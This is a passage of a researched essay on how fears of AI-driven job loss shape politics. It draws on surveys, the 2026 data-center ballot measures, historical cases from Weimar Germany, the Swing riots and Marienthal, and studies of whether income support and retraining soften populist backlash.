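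An earlier survey looked at beliefs about the whole economy. In November 2023, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians what happens to profits, prices, quality, wages and hiring when a firm adopts AI. They then used a statistical method that sorts people by the pattern of their answers:

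- 37.5% thought AI replaces workers' skills and makes products worse and dearer, so that only firms gain.
- 33.5% thought it makes workers better at their jobs and improves products, though many of them still expected less hiring.
- 17% mostly answered that they didn't know.
- 12% expected AI to make little difference to anything.

People who thought AI replaces workers were more likely to want taxes on AI and less immigration, especially of low-skilled workers, than people who thought AI helps workers. This partly resembles the reaction to robots, when workers at risk from machines turned against foreigners. But support for restricting trade was higher among people who thought AI helps workers.

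In the United States, people who thought AI replaces workers were more likely to have voted for Trump in 2020, while Canadians with the same belief were more likely to have voted in 2021 for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. ChatGPT did not exist at the time of either election, so these figures show which voters came to hold the belief, not how it changed their votes.

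Politicians may not share their voters' worries about AI and jobs. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often saw AI as helping workers, while the constituents were more likely to see it as replacing them. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the two groups' backgrounds.

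### What political messages about AI do

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether a politician could turn worry into action. They randomly assigned most respondents to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The optimistic one promised growth and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, gave reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group and people who read no statement.

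| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes the issue less likely to mobilize people, and that this helps explain why parties had avoided it. The table supports a narrower conclusion. A party campaigning against AI would use the pessimistic message, which greatly increased demand for intervention but did not make people more willing to sign, or significantly less willing.

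The statements mostly brought opinions closer together. The pessimistic one mainly affected the job worries of people who had started out optimistic. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement and still wanted to sign a petition were more likely to choose the balanced one. But the messages increased polarization among people who were not in work, education or training, and among those highly exposed to AI. Job losses would enlarge the first group, so the calming effect on the average respondent might not last. These are subgroup results, though, and some subgroups will stand out by chance.

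The experiment has other limits. About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did. The effect on policy views had disappeared when the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents about two months later. The survey also dates from October and November 2024, when AI systems were much weaker and candidates rarely campaigned on AI.

Fear of AI may instead lead people to withdraw from politics. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analyzed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who saw AI as destroying more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically active on questions of technology. The survey took place in April and May 2021 (Tognetti, 2026, *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*), before most respondents had used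 anything like ChatGPT. People who distrust their government may also expect the worst from new technology, which could help explain the link.

To separate cause from effect, the researchers ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI either replaces human labor or creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement expressed less trust in democracy and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI. Because the experiments compare the two scenarios, some of the difference may come from the job-creation scenario raising trust. The effect may also fade, as it did in the petition study. In LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests that telling people AI's future depends on democratic choices could change their beliefs about its effect on jobs.

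Lower trust could lead people not to vote, or to vote for a party that attacks democratic institutions. The experiments did not distinguish between these outcomes. In the earlier European data on automation, people in the worst financial difficulty mostly did not vote.

### What parties say in parliament

Politicians have mostly discussed AI as something to invest in. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A language model identified the speeches about AI and work and classified them without information on the speaker's party. Its relevance labels matched a researcher's in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

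Only 5,317 speeches, or one in 285, dealt with AI and work, though their share of all speeches roughly tripled over the period to nearly 0.6%. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were investment or other support for adopting AI, 21.8% were regulation or restriction, and 20.6% were training. Compensation made up 2.3%, even though Chueri and Törnberg counted shorter working hours and a basic income as well as ordinary benefits. Much of the proposed regulation had little to do with layoffs. The largest share, 36%, concerned copyright and protection for the media and creative workers, and 27% concerned safeguards against displacement.

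Party families differed less in how often they raised the subject than in what they said about it.

| Party family | How speakers described AI's effect on work | What they mainly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat, in about nine speeches in ten | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally | Investment |
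| Liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives | An opportunity, in more than three quarters of speeches | Investment |
| Radical right | An opportunity, in more than three quarters of speeches | Investment |

The radical right's enthusiasm for AI is the most surprising position, given the support it has among workers threatened by robots. But it won their votes without campaigning against robots, so it could still gain from AI job losses while supporting AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that adopting AI suits nationalist politics because politicians can present it as a source of national strength and warn of falling behind other countries.

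In their speeches, governing parties described AI more favorably than opposition parties of the same family, as one would expect of ministers with an economic strategy to defend. A party that praises AI in office may therefore speak less favorably of it after losing an election.

### Data centers and the 2026 midterms

The US debate became much more heated after those speeches. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against the data centers in 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centers outright, and four more banned those that use over 25 megawatts of power, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

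Such votes are most likely in places where residents have already organized against a project, so 40 out of 41 overstates how one-sided national opinion is. But polls also found widespread opposition. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers. Exit polls found that large majorities of midterm voters opposed having one built in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

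These votes were mostly about the data centers themselves. Opponents complained about water, noise, land and electricity demand. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, local control and land use among voters' concerns, along with the wider economic impact of AI. Worry about jobs may have made people less willing to tolerate the noise. But a resident who votes against a data center because of her electricity bill could be happy with AI at work, so the results are poor evidence of a reaction to AI job losses.

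Democrats used opposition to data centers to their advantage. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won his seat. In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end a sales-tax exemption for data centers, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after demanding a temporary halt to new ones (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Matthew Rodriguez, who co-founded a community organization in El Paso, told Ruddock's outlet that rural voters saw the same officials closing schools for lack of money and giving billions to data centers. This populist complaint is directed at companies and politicians, not foreigners.

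Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress, and that well-funded groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. How much this anger helped Democrats is unknown. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and CBS News (2026) attributes the Republicans' losses to economic issues in general, based on exit polls, so candidates who attacked data centers and won may have won for other reasons.

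### A division between parties or across them

A large majority can oppose data centers whether or not the parties are polarized over them. If Ohio had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 71% support for a temporary ban could mean that 71% of each party wanted one, or that 92% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans did. Only the second split, with its 42-point gap, would make data centers another source of partisan conflict.

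Much of the American evidence suggests that concern about AI is shared fairly evenly between Republicans and Democrats. The Ohio cities of Piqua, Urbana and Upper Sandusky all approved bans, and Trump easily carried their counties in 2024. The think tank Brookings reviewed surveys and described demand for AI regulation as bipartisan, though Democrats lean more toward government intervention. Opinion of AI itself is also divided, with 48% of likely voters viewing it favorably and 46% unfavorably in one February survey.

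Some of AI's best-known critics come from opposite ends of politics. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, warned in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centers nationwide. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and a leading voice of the nationalist right, told Axios in May 2025 that AI job losses would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

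Party leaders are further apart than this suggests. Borwein and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has allied itself closely with the big AI companies, although many Republican voters believe that AI replaces workers. Republican leaders therefore seriously disagree with part of their base, while Democratic candidates have begun to campaign on the issue. If voters follow their leaders, opinion could sort by party within a few years. The gap in fear of job loss that appeared in early 2026 may be a first sign. None of these studies measured affective polarization.

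The critics on the left and right can both support a halt to data centers, but they agree less about how to help workers. Sanders has called for a 32-hour working week and a tax on robots. Bannon, unlike Sanders, sees foreign workers as part of the problem and wants to end the visas that let American companies hire skilled workers from abroad.

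## What mass unemployment did to politics in the past

Chinese imports and robots put only a small share of any country's workers out of a job. The Great Depression put far more people out of work, and did so faster. In Germany, the number of unemployed rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932, while the Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from less than 3% to 37%. However, unemployed Germans were less likely than other Germans to vote for the Nazis.

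### Who voted for the Nazis

*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) estimates how each group voted from election and census totals for 681 local areas, because the ballot was secret. Suppose an area has 1,000 voters, 500 of them self-employed, and 600 people vote Nazi. Even if all 500 of the other voters chose the Nazis, at least 100 self-employed people must have done so too, so between 20% and 100% of the self-employed voted Nazi. A statistical model narrows this range by comparing areas with different mixes of occupations.

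In July 1932, 31% of eligible voters chose the Nazis (37% of those who voted). The table compares each group with that national figure.

| Group | Share of the workforce | Support for the Nazis in July 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, such as shopkeepers and small farmers | 16% | Far above average in most areas |
| Domestic employees and people working for relatives | 20% | Above average in Protestant areas, mostly below it in Catholic ones |
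| Blue-collar workers with jobs | 31% | No higher than average in Protestant areas |
| White-collar workers with jobs | 14% | No higher than average in Protestant areas |
| Unemployed | 18% | Below average |

King and colleagues explain the pattern by what each party offered. Shopkeepers could lose most of their income in the slump, but nobody could lay them off, so unemployment benefits were no use to them. The Communists wanted to abolish private property, while the Nazis promised to protect it and revive the economy. The unemployed already had a radical party that catered to them, and when they turned against the government they mostly voted Communist or, in Protestant areas, also Social Democratic. In Catholic areas, the Center Party kept many domestic and farm workers loyal, with help from the Church and its welfare organizations.

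These estimates are uncertain because the model estimates 30 unknown numbers for each area from only 11 known totals. Its results imply that nearly every self-employed person in some Protestant areas voted Nazi, which is hard to believe. The self-employed in Catholic areas with high unemployment were an exception to the pattern. They voted strongly for the Social Democrats and the Center Party, and King and colleagues could not find out why.

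Almost every group moved toward the Nazis to some extent, and King and colleagues explain only why some moved further than others. Mass unemployment could still have driven the overall swing by frightening people who had not lost their livelihoods. Shopkeepers, for example, feared losing their independence and having to take a job in a large firm. This explanation would match Kurer's finding about present-day workers in shrinking occupations.

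### Spending cuts and a failed bank

The government's response to the slump also seems to have helped the Nazis. From July 1930, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut public spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) tracks spending in 98 cities over the four national elections between 1930 and 1933. When a city's spending was one standard deviation lower, the Nazi share of its vote was 0.42 standard deviations higher (margin of error 0.15 to 0.68). Where health spending fell further, death rates were higher and the Nazis gained more votes.

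A city in a deep slump collects less tax and has to cut spending, so the slump rather than the cuts could explain the link between austerity and Nazi votes. To separate the two, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues predicted each city's cuts from how much it had relied on national funding beforehand. They also compared neighboring districts on either side of a state border, where budgets differed but economic conditions were similar. The link held in both analyses.

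But austerity cannot explain the Nazis' first breakthrough. They won 18% of the vote in September 1930, two months after the first decree, when the cuts had barely begun. The city results also don't rule out an effect of unemployment. In the main model, the estimated effect of unemployment was 0.57, larger than that of spending, but with a standard error of 0.36, the true effect could have been zero.

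Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, collapsed in July 1931 after a big textile company defaulted on its loans. Its failure provides a cleaner test because it hit some cities much harder than others. *Financial crises and political radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2021) used company handbooks and branch lists to identify which of 209 cities depended on the bank. Incomes in the dependent cities fell by about 8 percentage points more than the average drop of 14%. The Nazi vote share grew by 2.9 percentage points more there than elsewhere between September 1930 and July 1932. The two groups of cities had not differed in their support for the Nazis before the bank failed.

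Just under half the cities depended on Danatbank, so the extra votes come to about 1.3 of the 17 percentage points that the Nazis gained in the average city. This estimate leaves out any effect the banking crisis had on the whole country.

Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him for the crisis. In cities with a history of pogroms or of voting for antisemitic parties, the bank's failure added 6 points to the Nazi gain instead of 2.9. Dresdner Bank's failure was equally damaging but did not raise the Nazi vote in the same way, probably because the press largely ignored its managers.

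### Why other countries did not follow Germany

The American slump was about as severe as the German one, but no extremist party came close to power in the United States. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) looked for the reasons in 171 elections in 28 countries between the two world wars. They focused on parties that wanted to overthrow the political system and divided these parties into Communists and a far-right group they call fascist for short.

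A single year of poor growth did little to raise the fascist vote, but three such years had a larger effect. Where a fascist party already had support, its vote share was about 1.75 percentage points higher when growth over the previous three years was one standard deviation (12.7 points) lower. By this estimate, the deterioration in the German economy between 1928 and 1932 would have added 4.7 points to the fascist vote share. The actual increase was 40 points, or 19 if two older nationalist parties are counted as fascist throughout the period.

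A country's history made a large difference to how its voters reacted:

- In countries that had been democracies before 1914, the fascist vote rose by less than 1.5 points after 1929, and economic growth had almost no effect on it.
- In countries without that history, a slump like Germany's would have added 7.8 points.
- In countries that had lost the First World War, the fascist vote rose by more than 8 points after 1929, even leaving out Germany. It rose by 2.5 points in countries that had won or stayed neutral.

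De Bromhead and colleagues suggest that people who have voted regularly for decades come to regard even a government they oppose as legitimate. This explanation fits the United States and Britain. But with only 28 countries to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of long experience of democracy from that of other things the older democracies had in common. The electoral system probably mattered too, since extremist parties won fewer seats where they needed a larger share of the vote to enter parliament.

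Communist parties did not gain from falling growth in the same way, even though the Depression looked like the failure of capitalism they had predicted. From 1928, they had orders to treat social democrats as their main enemy, which ruled out alliances on the left. Many social democratic parties were still waiting for capitalism to collapse by itself, while fascists promised to intervene in the economy at once. Germany's unemployed, who did turn to the Communists, were therefore not typical of Europe.

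The researchers measured economic output, not unemployment. In the 1930s the two moved together, but AI could raise output while it reduces employment.

### Elections after financial crises

Far-right parties also gained after financial crises in more recent and much richer democracies. In *Going to extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) collected results from more than 800 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014. The figures for the far right begin in 1919 because earlier parties are too hard to classify.

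Far-right parties won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a financial crisis and about 10% in the five years after. When Funke and colleagues followed each recession year by year and controlled for growth and inflation, the typical gain was smaller, at about 30% of a party's previous share, enough to take a party from 10% of the vote to 13%. Far-left parties made no comparable gain. Strikes, riots and demonstrations also increased, and governments' majorities shrank. The far-right vote was still rising five years after the start of the recession, but most of the political effects had faded after ten years.

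In Norway, for example, the right-wing populist Progress Party won 3.7% of the vote in the election before the 1987 banking crisis and 13% in the one after. The pattern is clearer after the Second World War than before it, when Germany and Italy accounted for much of the increase.

Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect. Financial crises tend to cause deeper recessions, so Funke and colleagues also compared them with equally severe slumps in which the banks survived. Output fell by nearly 6% a year on average in those slumps, but the political reaction was still much weaker. The researchers suggest that voters can excuse a recession caused by a war or an oil shock, but see a financial crisis as the result of greed, favoritism and bad policy. Bank bailouts and disputes between debtors and creditors then add to the anger.

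This seems to conflict with the finding that slow growth by itself helped interwar fascists. But many of the worst slumps of the 1930s included banking crises, so the earlier study may have attributed some of the effect of bank failures to slow growth. Both results suggest that the number of people who lose their jobs is a poor predictor of the political reaction. It is unclear whether voters would find layoffs caused by AI as hard to excuse as a bank failure.

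### The riots against threshing machines

Unlike most of these people, English farm laborers in 1830 could not vote, and many of them attacked the machines that were taking their work. In winter, they depended on threshing, or beating grain from the stalks by hand, but farmers had begun to buy machines that did it with far fewer people. Starting that summer, laborers smashed these machines, burned barns and sent farmers threatening letters signed with the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

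Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots, which historians had also blamed on bad harvests, poor relief and the loss of common land. Nobody had counted the machines at the time, so the economists searched newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them and matched these to records of nearly 3,000 incidents. Parishes where a machine had been advertised were about twice as likely to have a riot, and the link was stronger for attacks on machines.

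Farmers might have bought machines because their laborers were already troublesome, so Caprettini and Voth used the soil's suitability for wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful, as an instrumental variable. Land better suited to wheat had more unrest. This rules out the reverse explanation, but wheat districts may have differed in other ways, such as relying more on seasonal labor. There is good evidence that the machines contributed to the riots, but weaker evidence on how much.

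The government put the rising down harshly. It hanged 19 people and shipped about 500 to Australia.

### Resignation in Marienthal

The people of Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna, did not riot when they lost nearly all their work. The village depended on one textile factory, which closed in stages in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when about three quarters of its 478 families had nobody in work, and published the results as *Marienthal* (1933). They collected diaries and household budgets, visited families at home, and timed how fast people walked down the main street.

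The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. The number of books they borrowed from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging. Political organizations lost members. The researchers judged that 23% of families were unbroken, still making plans and looking for work. Another 69% were resigned, keeping the household going but expecting nothing from the future. The remaining 8% had broken down in despair or apathy.

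The study covered only one village and had no similar village with a working factory for comparison. Although people in Marienthal became resigned, the far-right vote rose substantially in Austria as a whole during the Depression. The same slump can lead some people to give up on politics and radicalize others.

### Whether AI could lead to political violence

The political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada argues that AI is creating the conditions that preceded political violence in the past. His article, *Beyond Misuse* (2026), covers surveillance, warfare and damage to personal relationships as well as jobs. Applied to lost work, the argument runs as follows:

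1. AI costs people their income and the respect their skills once earned them, while a few companies collect most of the gains.
2. It spreads faster than governments can adapt benefits, retraining and regulation. People who are harmed conclude that there is no legitimate way to get help.
3. No identifiable person decided to harm them. Their anger shifts to whoever or whatever is visible, such as AI executives, data centers or the local politicians who approved them.
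4. A very small number of these people turn to violence.

Two attacks in April 2026 prompted part of the concern, though neither appears to have been about lost work. Someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers." Four days later, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The suspect had written that AI would probably lead to human extinction.

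Hundreds of millions of people have some grievance against AI, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Veilleux-Lepage accepts this and says that the conditions he describes are necessary for violence but not sufficient. This makes his argument easier to defend but less useful for prediction, because it does not establish how often those conditions lead to violence. In The National (2026), he adds that technology executives' talk of mass unemployment is making some people feel that violence is their only recourse.

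The riots of 1830 fit most of Veilleux-Lepage's argument. The laborers had lost their winter wages to a machine and had no vote. Other research he cites found that their attacks delayed the spread of threshing machines in the affected counties. But the laborers knew which farmer owned the machine, and Veilleux-Lepage himself notes that discontent is more likely to turn into action when people have someone specific to blame. If AI makes it harder to say who is responsible for job losses, it might reduce violence instead of redirecting it.

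Most families in Marienthal had very little left to lose, and they became passive. This is harder to reconcile with the prediction that mass unemployment would cause an explosion of anger. Wilkins's *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis* applies Veilleux-Lepage's argument to a future in which millions of people have nothing left to lose.

Many Germans harmed by the slump voted for the Nazi Party, whose worst violence came after it took power. Doerr and colleagues found that attacks on synagogues in 1938 and later deportations of Jews were more common in the cities that Danatbank's failure had hurt. Open elections gave angry voters an alternative to rioting, but also let them give state power to people who would use it against a minority.

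## Whether income support and retraining soften the reaction

In the early 1930s, the Nazis gained more votes in German cities that made deeper cuts to public spending. If the cuts made the reaction worse, *compensation* (public income support or other transfers to people who lose from economic change) might make it milder. Governments could then limit the political damage from AI job losses without slowing AI down. Studies of Britain, Italy and the United States give this idea some support, but research on automation is less encouraging.

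### Benefit cuts and the Brexit vote

Britain's coalition government began cutting welfare in 2010, and many of the cuts took effect in 2013. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2018) tested whether they helped the anti-EU party UKIP. The size of the cuts varied widely by area. Fetzer's later summary, also titled *Did austerity cause Brexit?*, cites earlier estimates that they would cost the average working-age adult about £440 a year, but £914 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town, and £177 in the City of London.

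UKIP's support grew more in the districts that lost more from the cuts, and only after the cuts took effect. In a district with an average loss, the cuts added an estimated 3.6 percentage points to UKIP's vote share in the 2014 European elections and 11.6 points in the last local elections before the 2016 referendum.

Poor districts lost the most because more of their residents claimed benefits, so anything else that turned poor places toward UKIP after 2010 could look like an effect of the cuts. Fetzer therefore also used a survey of about 40,000 households to track changes in the same people, which local trends can't easily explain. One reform, the "bedroom tax," reduced housing benefit for social housing tenants with a spare bedroom. Affected households fell behind on their rent or moved somewhere smaller, and they became more supportive of UKIP. People who lost benefits also became more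 likely to say that public officials don't care.

The link between UKIP votes and the referendum result is less certain. Fetzer estimated the cuts' effect on the Leave vote from their effect on UKIP's vote, because the two votes matched closely across districts. That match may not hold for the votes that the cuts produced. *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (Fetzer, 2019) attributes 6 to 11 of Leave's 52 percentage points to the cuts, and about 35 to people who had opposed EU membership all along. But Leave would have lost with two points fewer, so the cuts could have decided the result even if the lower figure is three times too high.

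Some of these people had already lost work to Chinese imports. In the British regions most exposed to import competition, the number of benefit claimants rose steadily until 2010, when the cuts stopped the increase. This may help explain why the vote against the EU came so long after the imports did.

In a wider study of Western countries since the early 1990s, Baccini and Sattler (2020) found that austerity raised support for populists in regions with many low-skilled or manufacturing workers, but had little effect elsewhere. This suggests that cuts do the most political damage where people are already struggling. Public services may matter as well as income. Leonardi and Fregoni (2024) found that populist votes in Italian elections between 2008 and 2018 were clearly linked to hospital closures, but only weakly to the cost of losing a job.

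### European money in southern Italy

Evidence that cuts do harm doesn't prove that extra help works. In *Populist Voting and Losers' Discontent*, Albanese, Barone and de Blasio (2019) tested whether it does by comparing regions on either side of a border in southern Italy. The EU gives more development money to regions whose output per person is below 75% of the EU average. Campania and Puglia, south of the border, qualified, while Lazio and Molise, to the north, did not.

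Municipalities within 50 kilometers of the border were similar in education, industry and exposure to imports and immigration, but those on the southern side received about €125 more per resident, or 0.7% of local output per person. Albanese and colleagues compared how the two sides voted in the 2013 general election. They averaged experts' ratings of how populist each party was, weighted by the party's local vote share.

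The average was about 5% lower on the side that received more money. *Populist voting and losers' discontent*, the published version by Albanese, Barone and de Blasio (2022), reports a 9% drop. Even 5% is substantial, because it was nearly one standard deviation across municipalities. The border also separates regional governments, which may differ in more than their funding, although the researchers found no gap in a measure of how well local administrations worked.

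However, the money didn't increase votes for other parties. Populist parties lost votes, but turnout was also 9 points lower, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU. Some people who would have cast a protest vote seem to have stayed at home. That makes a populist victory less likely, but it is poor evidence of restored trust in mainstream parties.

EU funding also had no link to the Leave vote in the Brexit referendum, according to two studies that Albanese and colleagues cite. One of the studies speculated that British voters saw the money as "a handout and a symbol of foreign dependence."

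### Help for American workers who lost jobs to trade

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. A group of workers, their union or their employer petitioned the Labor Department. If the department agreed that trade had caused the job losses, the workers could get retraining and income support while they trained. Decisions often came months after the legal deadline. The department's authority to approve new petitions lapsed in July 2022.

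Kim and Pelc, in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, found that US counties with a history of successful petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) made fewer demands for protection from imports than other counties with similar import competition. Kim and Pelc (2021), in *How Responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?*, used 20 years of petitions and found that the program had become less responsive to import shocks since the 1990s. Donald Trump did better in 2016 in the places where it responded less. Ritchie and You, in *Trump and trade*, likewise associate TAA benefits with lower support for Trump in the 2016 primaries and general election.

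These designs are weaker than the Italian one because somebody has to organize a petition, and a town with an active union may both file more petitions and vote more Democratic. Bisbee found that trade-related layoffs made people more protectionist but had little or no effect on their presidential votes in 2012, 2016 or 2020. Bisbee used the TAA program to measure exposure, so many of the laid-off workers could get its help. That help may be one reason votes barely changed, or the layoffs may have had little effect on votes for it to soften.

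The Cato Institute's *Walking Trade Adjusted Eggshells* argues that if Trade Adjustment Assistance was meant to win support for trade, it failed. The program may have softened the reaction in the places it reached but been too small to affect national politics. It would also have done little about AI job losses, because workers replaced by software didn't qualify and graduates who can't find a first job have no lost job to base a petition on.

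### Why the same help may do less against automation

The political scientist Jane Gingrich found in 2019 that social spending had not stopped voters exposed to automation from moving toward right-wing populists. Even so, she thinks that social programs have probably prevented much radicalization after economic shocks and that cutting them may cause a backlash, according to *Does automation increase support for the far right?* (Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan, 2024). But she argues that compensation works less well against automation than it did against globalization, because the workers affected could lose status as well as income.

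The same review describes a study by Daphne Halikiopoulou and Tim Vlandas that seems to contradict Gingrich's. They found that across Europe, rising unemployment helped the far right only where unemployment benefits and protection against dismissal were weak.

Both findings could be true because they concern different people. Unemployment benefits go to people who have lost their jobs, but Kurer found that people in routine jobs moved to the political right while they were still employed in them. Good benefits may make a bookkeeper less worried about losing her job, but they don't stop her occupation from shrinking.

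Cutting support may also have a larger effect than adding it. Suppose two countries pay an unemployed worker £200 a week, one after raising the benefit from £150 and the other after cutting it from £250. The two countries look the same in a study that compares levels of spending, but their unemployed workers probably feel very differently about the government. In a model by Tabellini and co-authors, people judge their income against a reference point, and those who fall short of it prefer a risky candidate to a safe one, even if the risky candidate promises less redistribution.

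A third possibility is that generous welfare lowers support for the populist radical right among some voters and raises it among others. *Cushion or Catalyst?* (2018), published by the think tank Agenda Austria, found that economically vulnerable people were less likely to vote for these parties in countries that redistributed more. But immigration also mattered more to voters' choices in those countries, so the parties attracted people with fairly moderate views on it. The two effects could cancel out in a national average.

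Retraining may appeal less to workers than to politicians. Jacobs and colleagues report that in European surveys, workers more exposed to automation wanted more redistribution but less social investment, a category that includes training. Members of parliament who discuss AI and work propose training about nine times as often as compensation.

### What a guaranteed income would not replace

If people lose more than pay when they lose a job, even generous income support will not make up for the whole loss. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026 to find out how much would remain uncovered. Google DeepMind, an AI developer where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

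Respondents rated how much they cared about different aspects of work, and Jacobs sorted 6,224 of them into four profiles by what they rated highest. Respondents also said whether they would quit if guaranteed a percentage of their current pay, starting at 60% and rising to 120%. The last two columns of the table show what respondents said they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income, and they could choose more than one activity.

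| What the worker values most | Share of workers | Would refuse to quit at 120% of pay | Would seek paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society ("intrinsic") | 33% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Pay and benefits ("transactional") | 26% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Belonging and company ("community") | 23% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
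| Recognition ("status-driven") | 17% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

In the survey, about three quarters of all workers said they would quit in exchange for their full pay, and slightly more than half said they would for 80% of it. But 20% said they would keep working even if offered 120%, and the share was nearly the same among low earners (21%) and high earners (22%). The choice was hypothetical, so the number who would actually keep working could be quite different.

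The four profiles are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Nearly a third of the classified workers gave their top rating to two or three aspects of work. Jacobs assigned these workers to the rarest of their tied profiles, so people who cared just as much about pay were often counted in one of the other three. The 26% therefore understates how many people put pay first or equal first. The Indian sample, which Jacobs recruited online, consists mostly of urban graduates.

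Status-driven workers demanded the least to quit, which suggests that lost status is not the main thing money can't replace. Half of them would leave for 70% of their pay, while it would take 90% for half of the workers who mainly value purpose to leave. But many of the status-driven workers planned to use the income to look for something better or start a business, and good jobs would probably be scarcer if AI were displacing people in large numbers. Leaving by choice is also less humiliating than being replaced.

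Jacobs then looked at politics. White-collar workers were more likely than manual and service workers to think AI would replace their jobs within ten years (40% against 29%). Jacobs expected this threat to provoke a stronger reaction among people who value work for more than its pay. In the table, a positive number in the second column means people in that profile were more pessimistic than average about AI's effect on their country's politics. The last two columns show what changed when the perceived threat to a person's own job was one standard deviation higher.

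| Profile | Pessimism about AI's effect on politics (standard deviations) | Change in pessimism with higher threat | Change in populist or right-wing voting (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | −0.02 | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| Transactional | +0.19 | −0.08 | +0.03 |
| Community | −0.03 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Status-driven | −0.16 | −0.30 | +0.10 |

People who thought AI would take their own job were less pessimistic about its political effects, the opposite of what Jacobs expected. Many of them also thought AI would be good for jobs in their industry. The changes in voting are small, and none is statistically significant. An increase of 0.10 in log-odds would raise a 20% chance of voting for such a party to just under 22%.

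The expected pattern appeared only when Jacobs measured threat differently, by asking whether AI would harm the number and quality of jobs in a person's industry. In every profile, people who expected more harm were more pessimistic, and the link was stronger in the three profiles that value something besides pay. In Britain, people who expected such harm were also more likely to believe the system is rigged for the rich and powerful. But someone who is gloomy about AI in general will expect it to harm both jobs and politics, so part of the link between threat and pessimism comes from the similarity of the questions.

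Jacobs stresses that none of these associations shows cause and effect. Distrust of the political system could make people fear AI, and having a rewarding job could lead someone to value purpose over pay. The survey is fairly good evidence that money alone won't satisfy everyone who loses work to AI, but so far it offers no evidence that the people left unsatisfied will vote for populists.

### Paying for support when wages shrink

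Even support that replaces only income could be hard to afford. Governments raise much of their revenue from wages, through income tax and social insurance contributions. If AI displaces many workers, this revenue falls just as more people need help.

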